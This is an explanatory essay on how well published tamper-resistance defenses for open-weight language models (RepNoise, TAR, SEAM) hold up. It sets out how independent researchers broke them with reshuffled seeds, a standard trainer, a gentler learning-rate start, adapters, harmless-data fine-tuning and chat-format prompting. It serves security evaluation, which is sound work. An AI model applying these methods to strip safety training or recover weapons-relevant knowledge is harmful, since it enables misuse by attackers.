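# Independent researchers breaking published tamper-resistance defenses as informal certification

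## What a tamper-resistance claim says and what would certify it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing one, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Tamper resistance is how much deliberate modification those protections withstand. Several research groups have published methods meant to increase it, including RepNoise and TAR (both 2024), and other groups have then attacked those methods. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the field still lacked standard procedures for testing models against tampering. A developer or regulator who wants to know whether a defense works must therefore rely on the defenders' own tests and whatever attacks other researchers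 happened to try.

### Safeguards inside the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers that together determine what text it produces. A fairly small model has about eight billion of them. In each step of training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. A random seed determines whatever the process leaves to chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

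Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which takes less memory and money. Researchers then score the resulting model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with fixed scoring rules. WMDP, for example, is a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Random guessing scores 25% on it, so a developer who claims to have removed the knowledge hopes to see about 25% before and after an attack.

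A safeguard is anything developers train into a model's weights to stop harmful use, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests or a lack of dangerous knowledge. Tampering means changing the weights or activations (the intermediate values the model computes while processing a prompt) to remove a safeguard. Most of the research concerns fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list other methods, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

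Companies that run a model on their own servers can also filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for misuse, ban customers and withdraw a bad version. They lose these protections once the weights are published, because people can run the model themselves without the filters, nobody else sees their prompts, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats moderation, monitoring and access controls as inapplicable to open-weight models. The remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the attacker can also fully access. According to Casper and colleagues, ordinary methods such as safety fine-tuning and unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) have consistently failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

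### The parts of a claim

The claim "this model resists fine-tuning" can be tested only if it specifies a threat model (who is attacking and with what data), an attack budget (how much fine-tuning they can do), a measure of harm that defines failure, and a measure of how useful the model remains. If any of these is missing, a defense can look effective for reasons other than tamper resistance.

The threat model states what an attacker may do, what they may know and what resources they may use. For instance, it specifies whether the attacker may use LoRA or prune the model, and whether they know which defense is in place. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, urge defenders to try adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. That knowledge is hard to rule out for a published method, since the attacker can read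 the paper. Rosati and colleagues also point out that a defender will almost never have the attacker's own examples, so a defense built with one set of harmful texts has to hold against a different set, and preferably against a different kind of harm.

The threat model includes a budget for the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues measure in steps of harmful fine-tuning. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps, on some agreed measure, and φ the most harm the defender will accept. A defense has strong resistance if f(t) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains. It has weak resistance if f(t) ≤ φ only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker's budget allows. Rosati and colleagues thought that cryptographic locks on the weights might provide strong resistance, though a model locked that way is no longer open for anyone to alter.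 For ordinary open weights, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model. If they are right, every realistic claim is one of weak resistance, which is meaningless unless it states the number of steps.

The number also needs a unit. Researchers measure resistance in tokens (fragments of text), steps, compute and effort, and the choice changes how results look. Casper and colleagues contrast defenders' reports of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* with outside teams' attacks, which have found resistance to several hundred *steps* at best. Part of this gap may be a difference of units, because a step normally covers a whole batch of examples. At 32 examples to a batch, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. Money is probably the unit that matters most to a real attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack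 of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they leave open how far the need for suitable training data would hold an attacker back.

Researchers can't measure harm directly before it happens, so they use a proxy, such as a WMDP score or the share of harmful questions that the model answers. Qi and colleagues point out that a model may score low because it fails to produce the right answer letter, yet still give the information in free text. The choice of threshold, φ, matters as much as the choice of proxy. Rosati and colleagues discuss setting φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. They also discuss a laxer test, which a defended model passes if it ends up less harmful than an undefended model that has been successfully attacked. They accept this test as an early research goal but do not think that passing it makes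 something a defense.

A model that produces only noise is safe but useless, so Rosati and colleagues also require stability, meaning that the defended model should perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks. They add an optional condition, trainability, under which harmless fine-tuning still works about as fast as before. They reason that if a defense blocks ordinary customization, people with no bad intent have a motive to undo it. Usefulness matters to attackers too, because an attacker gains little from a model that has lost its competence along with its refusals.

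*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a modest result but comes fairly close to a complete claim, because another team would know what to check. The paper attacks its own defense, BECON, by fine-tuning on harmful instructions from a public dataset at several learning rates and training lengths. It then reports harmfulness, accuracy on four general benchmarks, and how well the model still learns three harmless tasks. It concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and that stronger resistance comes with some loss of overall performance.

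### Accidents and attackers

A "durable" safeguard might survive accidents or attacks, and Qi and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users who unintentionally remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on, for instance, customer-service transcripts. Worst-case security concerns determined attackers who want the refusals gone. A defense may help a good deal with accidents and hardly at all with attackers. Qi and colleagues count that as progress, provided the paper makes clear which problem the defense addresses. But they take worst-case security to be the standard that matters when the feared misuse is catastrophic.

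Suppose a defense holds the WMDP score at 25% in nineteen test attacks but lets it rise to 65% in the twentieth. The average is 27%, which is a fair summary for a user who picks settings blindly, but an attacker will look for the twentieth. Repeated runs also help the attacker. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, depending on the seed, an attacker who runs it five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success.

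### A safe rated for fifteen minutes

Certifying limited resistance to expert attackers is an old practice outside AI. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 safe rating from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organization. It certifies that a safe can withstand an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is burglar-proof.

According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, by the manufacturer American Security, a safe fails if two skilled testers open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches within the time limit, which counts only the time they spend using tools. American Security's *UL Rated Safes* adds that the testers study the drawings and engineering specifications beforehand and have around 20 minutes to plan, advantages that a regular burglar lacks. In research on model defenses, this is called an adaptive attack. ULSE's *Standard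 for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), which defines the TL-15 class, limits the plain TL-15 test to the door and front face. Safes whose bodies are also tested belong to a separate class, TL-15X6.

The TL-15 rating doesn't cover the back of a safe, so a burglar who cuts through the back hasn't shown the rating to be wrong. Similarly, a break of a model's defense is a published result in which the defense fails inside the threat model its paper claimed. If a paper claims resistance only to fine-tuning and someone defeats the defense by pruning, that failure is outside the claim and doesn't make it false. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model should still care about such failures, since real attackers have no reason to stay inside a paper's threat model.

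Safes are also rated in grades. For gun safes, UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels, from five minutes against one technician with common hand tools to ten minutes against the most advanced toolsets. The standard for the middle level, in a text from the testing company Intertek, states nearly all its terms in one sentence: the container must resist the opening of its door, or a six-square-inch hole through the door or front, against the listed tools for ten minutes of net working time. A claim about a model could be written the same way, here with invented numbers: "After any fine-tuning run of up to 1,000 steps of 32 examples, full or LoRA, with any data, learning rate and seed, the WMDP score stays below 30%; before the attack, the model scores within two points of the undefended version on general benchmarks."

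The comparison makes model defenses look better than they are in one respect. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful when an alarm may bring somebody within that time, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model on their own machine. That person also needs to succeed only once, because they can then upload the stripped copy for everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

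### Breaks and survivals

UL, a third party, attacks a safe and issues a certificate if it holds. Tamper resistance has at most informal certification, meaning confidence in a defense because independent attackers have tried and failed to break it. No organization issues a certificate, and nobody is required to attempt an attack or report a failed one.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that we can declare a system insecure by watching it fail, but no observation lets us declare an arbitrary system secure. A system with no known flaws may be secure, or it may have flaws that nobody has found yet. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, makes the same point from logic, since calling a system secure is a universal claim, which no amount of favorable evidence can confirm.

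Herley allows an exception where the claim commits to a time interval. This is what makes TL-15 testable, since after fifteen minutes of work the safe has either held or not. A step budget does the same for a model, but only for one attack at a time. "Any fine-tuning run of up to 1,000 steps" still takes in every combination of data, learning rate, seed and method, and Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. (UL has a smaller version of this problem, because its certificate rests on what its own testers managed to do.)

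One valid break refutes a tamper-resistance claim, while the absence of breaks supports it only to the extent that competent people have tried. A break is valid if the attack stays within the stated threat model and budget, harm crosses the stated threshold, and the model remains capable enough to be worth misusing. The defense may still have some value after its claim is refuted. For example, a defense that was claimed to withstand 1,000 steps but failed at 300 might still withstand 200. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the defenses they examined may make attacks harder in some cases.

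How much a survival is worth depends heavily on who did the attacking. Let b be the probability, before anyone tries, that a break exists, and let q be the chance that a given team would find it if it does. After n independent teams have tried and failed, the probability that a break exists is

b(1 − q)ⁿ / [b(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − b].

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability b that a break exists is 0.8. If three strong teams each have an even chance of finding an existing break and all fail, the probability falls to one in three. Three failed casual attempts with q = 0.05 lower it only to 77%. The formula assumes that the teams work independently. If all three run the same standard fine-tuning script, their three failures provide little more evidence than one.

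## The defenses and the tests their own authors ran

RepNoise, TAR and the newer SEAM (2025) use different methods, but all aim to leave an attacker who fine-tunes the model with nothing useful. All three modify a finished model before release, whereas some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. The researchers who built each defense also attacked it, and others later tried to refute the results they reported.

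### How the defenses work

The loss is the error that each training step reduces. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers uses the gradient to reduce the loss on those answers. A defender can try to make that gradient useless, or make training with it take more compute.

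RepNoise takes the first approach. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training mostly routes around a model's harmful capabilities and leaves them in place. The activations that the model computes while reading a harmful text still carry the information needed to continue it, so a little fine-tuning brings the behavior back. RepNoise is meant to destroy that information by training the model on the loss

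L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

Here ℓ_stability is the usual loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, and because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting them. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. If they matched pure noise, they would carry no information about the text that produced them, and an attacker would have little to use. α and β set the weights of the terms.

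The noise has to reach the early layers of the model's computation for the defense to work. When Rosati and colleagues kept the earliest layers fixed during defense training, attacks raised the model's harmfulness to about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the level strong attacks produced in an undefended model.

TAR trains against a simulated attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the program scores the attacked model and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would end in a worse place for the attacker. It repeats this 750 times, looking for weights θ that minimize

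λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a small set of these attacks. L_TR is a penalty on the state the attacker reaches, L_retain protects ordinary abilities, and the two λs balance them. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation, so the program treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

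When Tamirisa and colleagues used the reverse of the attacker's own loss as the penalty, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results from a penalty that rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability widely over possible next words. With this penalty, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its 64 steps.

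SEAM lets the attacker reduce the harmful loss but tries to make the model useless in the process. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compare two gradients, g_a for harmful answers and g_b for harmless ones. The central part of their loss is the cosine similarity of the two:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖).

SEAM trains the model to lower the cosine similarity between the gradient of the harmful loss, g_a, and the gradient of the harmless loss, g_b. This similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size η against g_a, the harmless loss changes by approximately −η(g_a · g_b), which is positive when the gradients oppose each other. Each step toward harmful answers should therefore make the model worse at harmless tasks.

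The SEAM loss has two further terms. One raises the loss on harmful data before release, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in taking them. The other trains refusals. The trap is limited because its approximation holds only for a small step from the released weights. Once the attacker has moved further, both gradients have changed and need not still oppose each other.

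### The attacker inside each training objective

A defender has to train against specific assumptions about what an attacker will do. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, and found that every one models the attacker in a limited way. They first divide the defenses by aim. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so "anchoring" defenses try to prevent the model from becoming harmful, while "self-destruction" defenses try to prevent it from staying capable. They then sort the training objectives into four templates, each of which adds something to ordinary training for safety and usefulness.

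| Template | Characteristic part of the loss | Picture of the attacker | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) | Shifts the weights or activations by a limited amount | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | −β · L_h(θ) + α · R_purge(θ) | Relies on the harmful representations present when the defender trained the model | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
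| Look-ahead | λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ) | Behaves like a short simulated attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | L_couple(θ) | Cannot improve on harmful data without losing ability on harmless data | SEAM, SDD |

L_align is the ordinary loss for safety and usefulness, and δ is any shift within a permitted set Δ, so a robust-basin defense trains for the worst small shift. L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations on harmful text. These two terms match those in the RepNoise loss almost exactly. In a look-ahead defense, R penalizes the simulated end state θ′. TAR uses this penalty to keep harmful knowledge out of the attacked model, while CTRAP uses it to make the attacked model collapse. L_couple ties progress on harmful data to damage on harmless data, which SEAM does through the gradients.

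Some defenses are hard to assign to a single row. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote as a robust-basin defense but discuss it with the look-ahead defenses. The second grouping seems better, because AntiDote trains the model against generated adversarial adapters. KT-IPA combines two templates, and SEAM also raises the harmful loss directly, much as RepNoise does.

A defense can be trained against only a finite set of attacks, but it can still work if its protection extends far enough beyond them. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack in TAR's training between 8 and 64 steps, then ran a real attack of 1,000 steps against each version. The attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then dropped, and longer simulations tended to delay the drop. TAR's protection lasted well beyond the 64 steps simulated in training. Zloczower and colleagues later tested six of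 the fifteen defenses with longer training and found some erosion in every run.

### What the original tests found

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-weight chat model from Meta. They attacked it with 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates, the highest less than three times the lowest. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model started at 0.05 and ended between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, while the RepNoise model ended between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, and the model trained that way scored around 0.75 after every attack.

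Qi and colleagues summarize this result by saying that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But *Representation Noising* mainly reports average classifier scores, and an average of 0.12 can come from many mildly bad answers or a few terrible ones. Either way, RepNoise did far better than the alternatives that Rosati and colleagues tried under the same conditions. It also did little damage to the model's other abilities. The defended model stayed within two points of the original on seven general benchmarks and learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

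Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, and that it is sensitive to its own training settings. When they left five categories of harm out of the defense training and attacked with those, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.14, but all the examples came from BeaverTails. Attacking with a different set of harmful questions could break the defense. RepNoise training on harmful questions also gave no protection against attacks that taught the model to write toxic text. Both failures matter in practice because a defender rarely has the attacker's data.

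They also found that ordinary customization could weaken the defense, even when the user meant no harm. After the RepNoise model had learned one of the harmless writing tasks, an attack that had previously brought it to only 0.08 brought it to 0.27.

The TAR paper made a broader claim. An early version reported "resistance to fine-tuning attacks up to 5,000 steps" and tests against 28 adversaries, each a particular fine-tuning attack. The main experiment removed proxy knowledge about biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model. On the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 24.0% before the attacks and 31.3% on average after them, compared with 57% to 60% for four other methods.

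TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions outside biology from 67.3% to 54.9%, a much larger loss than RepNoise caused. The TAR model could still learn, since harmless fine-tuning raised its economics score by 7.5 points without restoring the biosecurity knowledge.

A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, helped much less. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals worked 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary safety-trained model. The TAR team also ran this test on RepNoise, making them early outside testers of a rival defense, and the prompts worked 74.5% of the time. Their RepNoise model was built on an older base model than the others, and the attack data came from outside BeaverTails, so the result confirms a limit Rosati and colleagues had already admitted and doesn't count as a break.

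Wang and colleagues evaluated SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B. Their standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples, and they varied the learning rate over a tenfold range. SEAM kept harmfulness lower than any other defense they tested. At the highest learning rate, the model's average on four general benchmarks fell from about 51% to below 30%, with some scores close to random guessing. They describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, because an attack too weak to ruin the model also leaves it safe. Before any attack, SEAM lowered scores on the same benchmarks by less than one point.

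They also define failure, which makes the claim easier to check. A model counts as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its benchmark average stays above 30%. Their main series included attacks with adapters and different amounts of data, and none met both conditions.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on half of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the rest. Under the gentlest of five attacks, the model reached a harmfulness of 11.7% with a benchmark average of 49.7%, which met their own definition of a compromised model. The failure was narrow, since the undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack. They also tested mixtures of harmful and harmless data, and the most contaminated mixture left the SEAM model at 9.5%, just under the threshold, with its general ability intact. In both cases the attacker didn't face much of a dilemma,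 because the model had not self-destructed and was protected only by ordinary resistance, with little margin.

Wang and colleagues tried a few adaptive attacks, but they left to future work attacks that optimize for a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. That is a serious gap for a self-destructing defense, since an informed attacker would try to keep the model capable. The team also did not test very large models.

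The number of examples used in the attacks differs widely between these papers. RepNoise's main tests used at most 10,000, and SEAM's standard attack used 1,000. TAR's longest attacks went through by far the most, 320,000 at 64 per step, although most of its 28 attacks were much shorter.

### Twenty-eight attacks and one average

The TAR paper cites 5,000 steps and 28 adversaries together, but only two of the 28 biosecurity attacks ran for 5,000 steps, and the other 26 ran for 1,000. Twenty of the attacks used the same dataset and number of steps and differed in details such as learning rate or batch size. The simulated attackers in TAR's training had also used that dataset. Only four attacks, including the two long ones, used harmful text that was new to the defense.

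Only two of the 28 attacks used adapters. Every simulated attack in TAR's training had changed all the model's weights, so the training had not covered adapters. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance to them varied, as it did for some learning rates outside the training range. An attacker can use adapters every time, and they take fewer computing resources, but the two adapter attacks count for about 7% of the average.

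If both adapter attacks had restored the model's knowledge completely, to 70.5%, and the other 26 attacks had left it guessing at 25%, the average would still be only about 28%. The reported average of 31.3% is close to what four complete successes and 24 complete failures would give (31.5%), and also to what 28 attacks would give if each reached about 31%. The average hardly distinguishes these two cases, although an attacker can recover everything in the first by choosing the right method and nobody recovers much in the second. Adding twenty minor variants that fail would lower the 31.5% average to about 29% without making the model any safer.

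Tamirisa and colleagues published a chart of the individual attacks, so readers could check more than the average. They also gave counts for the other two subjects, where TAR resisted 23 of 24 attacks on chemical knowledge and 21 of 24 on cybersecurity. By the worst-case standard, TAR failed in both. The paper's definition of tamper resistance is more lenient, requiring only that safety stay high "across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks". But they write in the abstract that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and a single successful attack within the budget contradicts that claim.

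The choice of attacks also depended on how the defense developed. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the 28 attacks early on and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. One of these, a two-stage attack, restored the WMDP score to 63.9% on a version that had not been trained against anything similar. That version's average score across all 28 attacks was 50.2%. After they added a simulated version of a similar attack to the training, the two figures fell to 24.7% and 31.3%.

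They take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, and suggest that future work could easily handle adapters the same way. The experiment also shows how much a result can depend on whether the defender anticipated an attack, since this one omission changed the average by 19 points. Developers can patch a weakness found before release, but they can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

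Even in the chart of individual attacks, each score is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, whereas an attacker would keep the best of the three. Qi and colleagues looked at the separate runs when they repeated the tests on RepNoise and TAR.

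## Repeating the authors' tests on RepNoise and TAR

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published the results of further attacks on RepNoise and TAR. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers chose these two defenses because their developers had defined their threat models clearly and stated what would count as failure. They attacked the checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that the developers had released, and many of their tests changed only one detail of an attack the developers had already run.

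Qi and colleagues used only fine-tuning attacks, the only kind that either defense team had considered. For RepNoise, they mostly kept to the three learning rates in the original tests, because Rosati and colleagues had already said that higher ones could defeat it. For TAR, they attacked only the model meant to lack biosecurity knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had not released the chemical and cybersecurity versions, so those results got no outside check. Qi and colleagues also left out the version meant to protect refusals, because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

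### The same attacks in a different order

Rosati and colleagues attacked RepNoise with shuffling turned off, so the examples came in the same order every time. Their code also always chose the most likely next word when the attacked model answered test questions, so each attack could have only one outcome. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times, with the same weights, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier.

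With shuffling off, they reproduced the published figures, which also fell within the range of the five shuffled runs. Rosati and colleagues had therefore reported their results accurately. But at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as an undefended model after the same attack. The defense was claimed to resist this kind of attack, since the attacker used the same kind and amount of data as in the original tests and changed only the order. If one order in five defeats a defense, a test with a single fixed order has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

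Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the 28 attacks on TAR, again with five runs each. In the original tests, two of these attacks had left the model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions near chance, and the third had raised it to about 45%. The original scores again fell within the range of the new runs. However, the best run of each attack raised the score from about 25% to over 60%. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 71%.

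The result contradicts the 2024 claim even if the failed runs count toward the attacker's budget. The five runs took 1,000 steps each, or 5,000 in total, and Tamirisa and colleagues had named 1,000 to 5,000 steps as a reasonable budget for an attacker.

Qi and colleagues also found two possible faults in the TAR team's attack code. Either one could keep a new seed from changing the order of the examples, so Qi's team shuffled the data beforehand. If the faults affected the published tests, the three runs behind each score were much less independent than they looked.

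Five runs can show that an attack sometimes works, but they give a poor estimate of how often. If one run in five succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.5% to 72%. At 0.5%, an attacker would need 200 runs on average to succeed once. Casper and colleagues put the cost of a long attack at tens of dollars, so 200 would cost thousands, which an attacker may still be able to afford. Qi and colleagues recommend that defenders report the worst result over several seeds, because defenders can't control which seed an attacker uses.

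### A standard trainer

Both defense teams had written their own trainer, the program that carries out fine-tuning, for their attacks. Qi and colleagues replaced these with a standard trainer from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used software for open-weight models. The attacks on RepNoise then succeeded more often and more consistently, and the defended model ended up about as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful.

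When researchers write their own attack to test a defense, it can be weaker than they intended. Training code processes examples in batches and adds meaningless padding to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The RepNoise attack code computed the loss on the padding and the questions as well as the harmful answers, so some of the training went into predicting padding. Qi and colleagues corrected the code to compute the loss only on the answers.

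They call the trainer the only difference between the two sets of RepNoise attacks, but their appendix lists both the corrected loss and a more random way of choosing words when the model answers, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. This makes little difference to the verdict, since the defended and undefended models went through the same procedure and a real attacker is free to use code without mistakes. RepNoise failed under conditions that Rosati and colleagues claimed it could withstand.

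Another flaw in the original RepNoise tests was that about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data Rosati and colleagues had used to train the defense and to attack it. This overlap could have made the defense look stronger or helped the attacker, since both had trained on most of the questions. To find out whether it explained their results, Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions that did not overlap with each other or with the defense's training data. They took both sets from BeaverTails because Rosati and colleagues had claimed protection only against data of that kind. After the attacks, the models with and without RepNoise did not differ significantly.

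### Why some attacks on TAR failed

Some of the original attacks failed against TAR quite often, even with the new seeds. Qi and colleagues found that the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of these runs, when the gradients were extremely large. Large gradients produce large changes to the weights, and the researchers suspect that these early changes damaged the model too badly for the rest of the attack to restore its performance.

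If so, an attacker could get past the defense by keeping the early changes small. Qi and colleagues tested this with a gentler start to training. Their attack differed from one of the original attacks only in its learning rate schedule, and needed no noticeable extra computation. The sudden rise in the loss largely disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero. The original attack had given erratic results, but the new one largely restored the model's WMDP biosecurity score every time.

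The experiment supports the diagnosis but doesn't quite prove it. The new attack also changed the learning rate later in the run, so the gentler start may not be the only reason the attack succeeded. In their main text, Qi and colleagues write only that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" unstable early training, but in an appendix they call the instability the key reason that TAR hinders attackers.

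Tamirisa and colleagues changed TAR's penalty during development because the first version held attackers back for only a few steps. Qi and colleagues' evidence suggests that the finished defense still got much of its strength from the first steps of an attack.

The gentler start is an adaptive attack, and the 2024 claim covers it. Tamirisa and colleagues limited the attacker's computation but did not rule out any way of setting the learning rate, and they varied the learning rate schedule in their own tests. Slightly modified attacks had also defeated many published defenses for image classifiers, and Qi and colleagues hoped that research on open-weight models would avoid the same outcome.

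They also confirmed that adapter attacks largely defeat TAR. They suggest this could count as a security failure under any threat model that lets attackers use adapters, which the TAR team's own tests allowed.

TAR may still be useful against some attackers, and Qi and colleagues say that later changes might make either defense more durable. They did not try to measure how much harder the defenses make an attack on average, which would matter to a developer who expects mostly unskilled attackers.

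### Recovery from harmless data

Rosati and colleagues wrote that RepNoise "works by removing information about harmful representations", and Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR on an unlearning method. Qi and colleagues proposed testing whether such methods remove a subject from a model by fine-tuning the model on data that contains nothing about that subject. If the model's knowledge of the subject returns, the new data can't have supplied it, so the information must have stayed in the weights.

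They tried this on RepNoise with two sets of 100 harmless examples, neither of which contained harmful questions. One set taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples could largely restore the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Each attack took less than half the computation of the largest attack in the original RepNoise tests.

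Qi and colleagues selected the harmless Alpaca examples with a method from earlier research on benign data that weakens safety training, rather than at random. They also put the test questions for the persona attack into the same persona prompt. A user who fine-tunes on 100 ordinary examples might not see the same effect, but an attacker can choose the examples deliberately.

Rosati and colleagues had warned that RepNoise might protect only against data similar to its own training data, so this failure falls outside their claim of tamper resistance. It does count against their explanation of how the defense works, because 100 harmless examples could hardly have restored the information if RepNoise had erased it.

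Qi and colleagues attacked TAR by fine-tuning the model on the retain set, which is text covering knowledge the defense is supposed to preserve. This largely restored the WMDP biosecurity score. The 2024 claim covers this attack, because Tamirisa and colleagues placed no restriction on the data and the attack ran for 1,000 steps.

The TAR result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the RepNoise result. The retain set came from a biology dataset, and a model might learn enough general biology from it to answer some expert-level questions. The attack also used nearly three times as much computation as other attacks of the same length. But under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on the biology data also restored the model's scores on chemical security and cybersecurity. The biology texts probably didn't teach the model cybersecurity. Training on them more likely undid a general disturbance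 that the defense had caused, which fits with the idea that the knowledge was still there.

An experiment on image classifiers supports the same reading. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied models that had supposedly forgotten particular training images. Accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50% after unlearning and rose to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retained images alone. Recognizing particular pictures is much simpler than knowing a field of biology, but in this experiment the fine-tuning data definitely excluded the forgotten examples.

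Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a defense removes dangerous knowledge or only hides it, because an attacker may be able to recover hidden knowledge by training the model on harmless text. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker has to find dangerous material and teach it to the model, which could be the hardest part of the attack.

### A different prompt format

Qi and colleagues also found knowledge in the first released TAR checkpoint without changing its weights. The usual way to run WMDP is to give the model a question as plain text and check which of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability of coming next. The checkpoint scored 24.0% on this test, slightly below chance. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions into the chat format that Llama-3 models normally use. The model tended to reply in sentences, so they had human readers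 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identify the option given in each reply. The checkpoint scored above 45% whether the humans or GPT-4o read the replies.

Reading the full replies was important because scoring only the first letter understated what the models knew when the questions came in chat format. The defended checkpoint scored 30.0% that way, and even the undefended model, which had not forgotten any biology, dropped from 71.1% to 56.5%. Under the usual scoring, adding only the special marker that opens a text also revealed some of the defended checkpoint's knowledge, raising its score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

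The TAR team had measured success by how close the model's score stayed to 25% after an attack, but the model could already score much higher than that before one. In some ways this was a more basic problem than a break of tamper resistance, since nobody had tampered with the model. The chat format was not a trick to get around the safeguard, because people ordinarily use such a model in that format.

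On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository, that they had found contamination in the instruction-following data used to train this checkpoint. That data was meant to preserve the model's ordinary behavior. They had trained a second checkpoint and asked people to use it for evaluations. According to Qi and colleagues, the contamination consisted of many examples related to biology. The defense had therefore trained the model to forget biology on some data and retain it on other data. The contaminated data consisted of instructions and answers, which may also explain why the knowledge showed up in the chat format.

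Qi and colleagues say that the TAR team released the new checkpoint independently, after Qi's group had finished evaluating the old one. Qi's group also tested the new checkpoint, and its WMDP score stayed near chance in every prompt format they tried.

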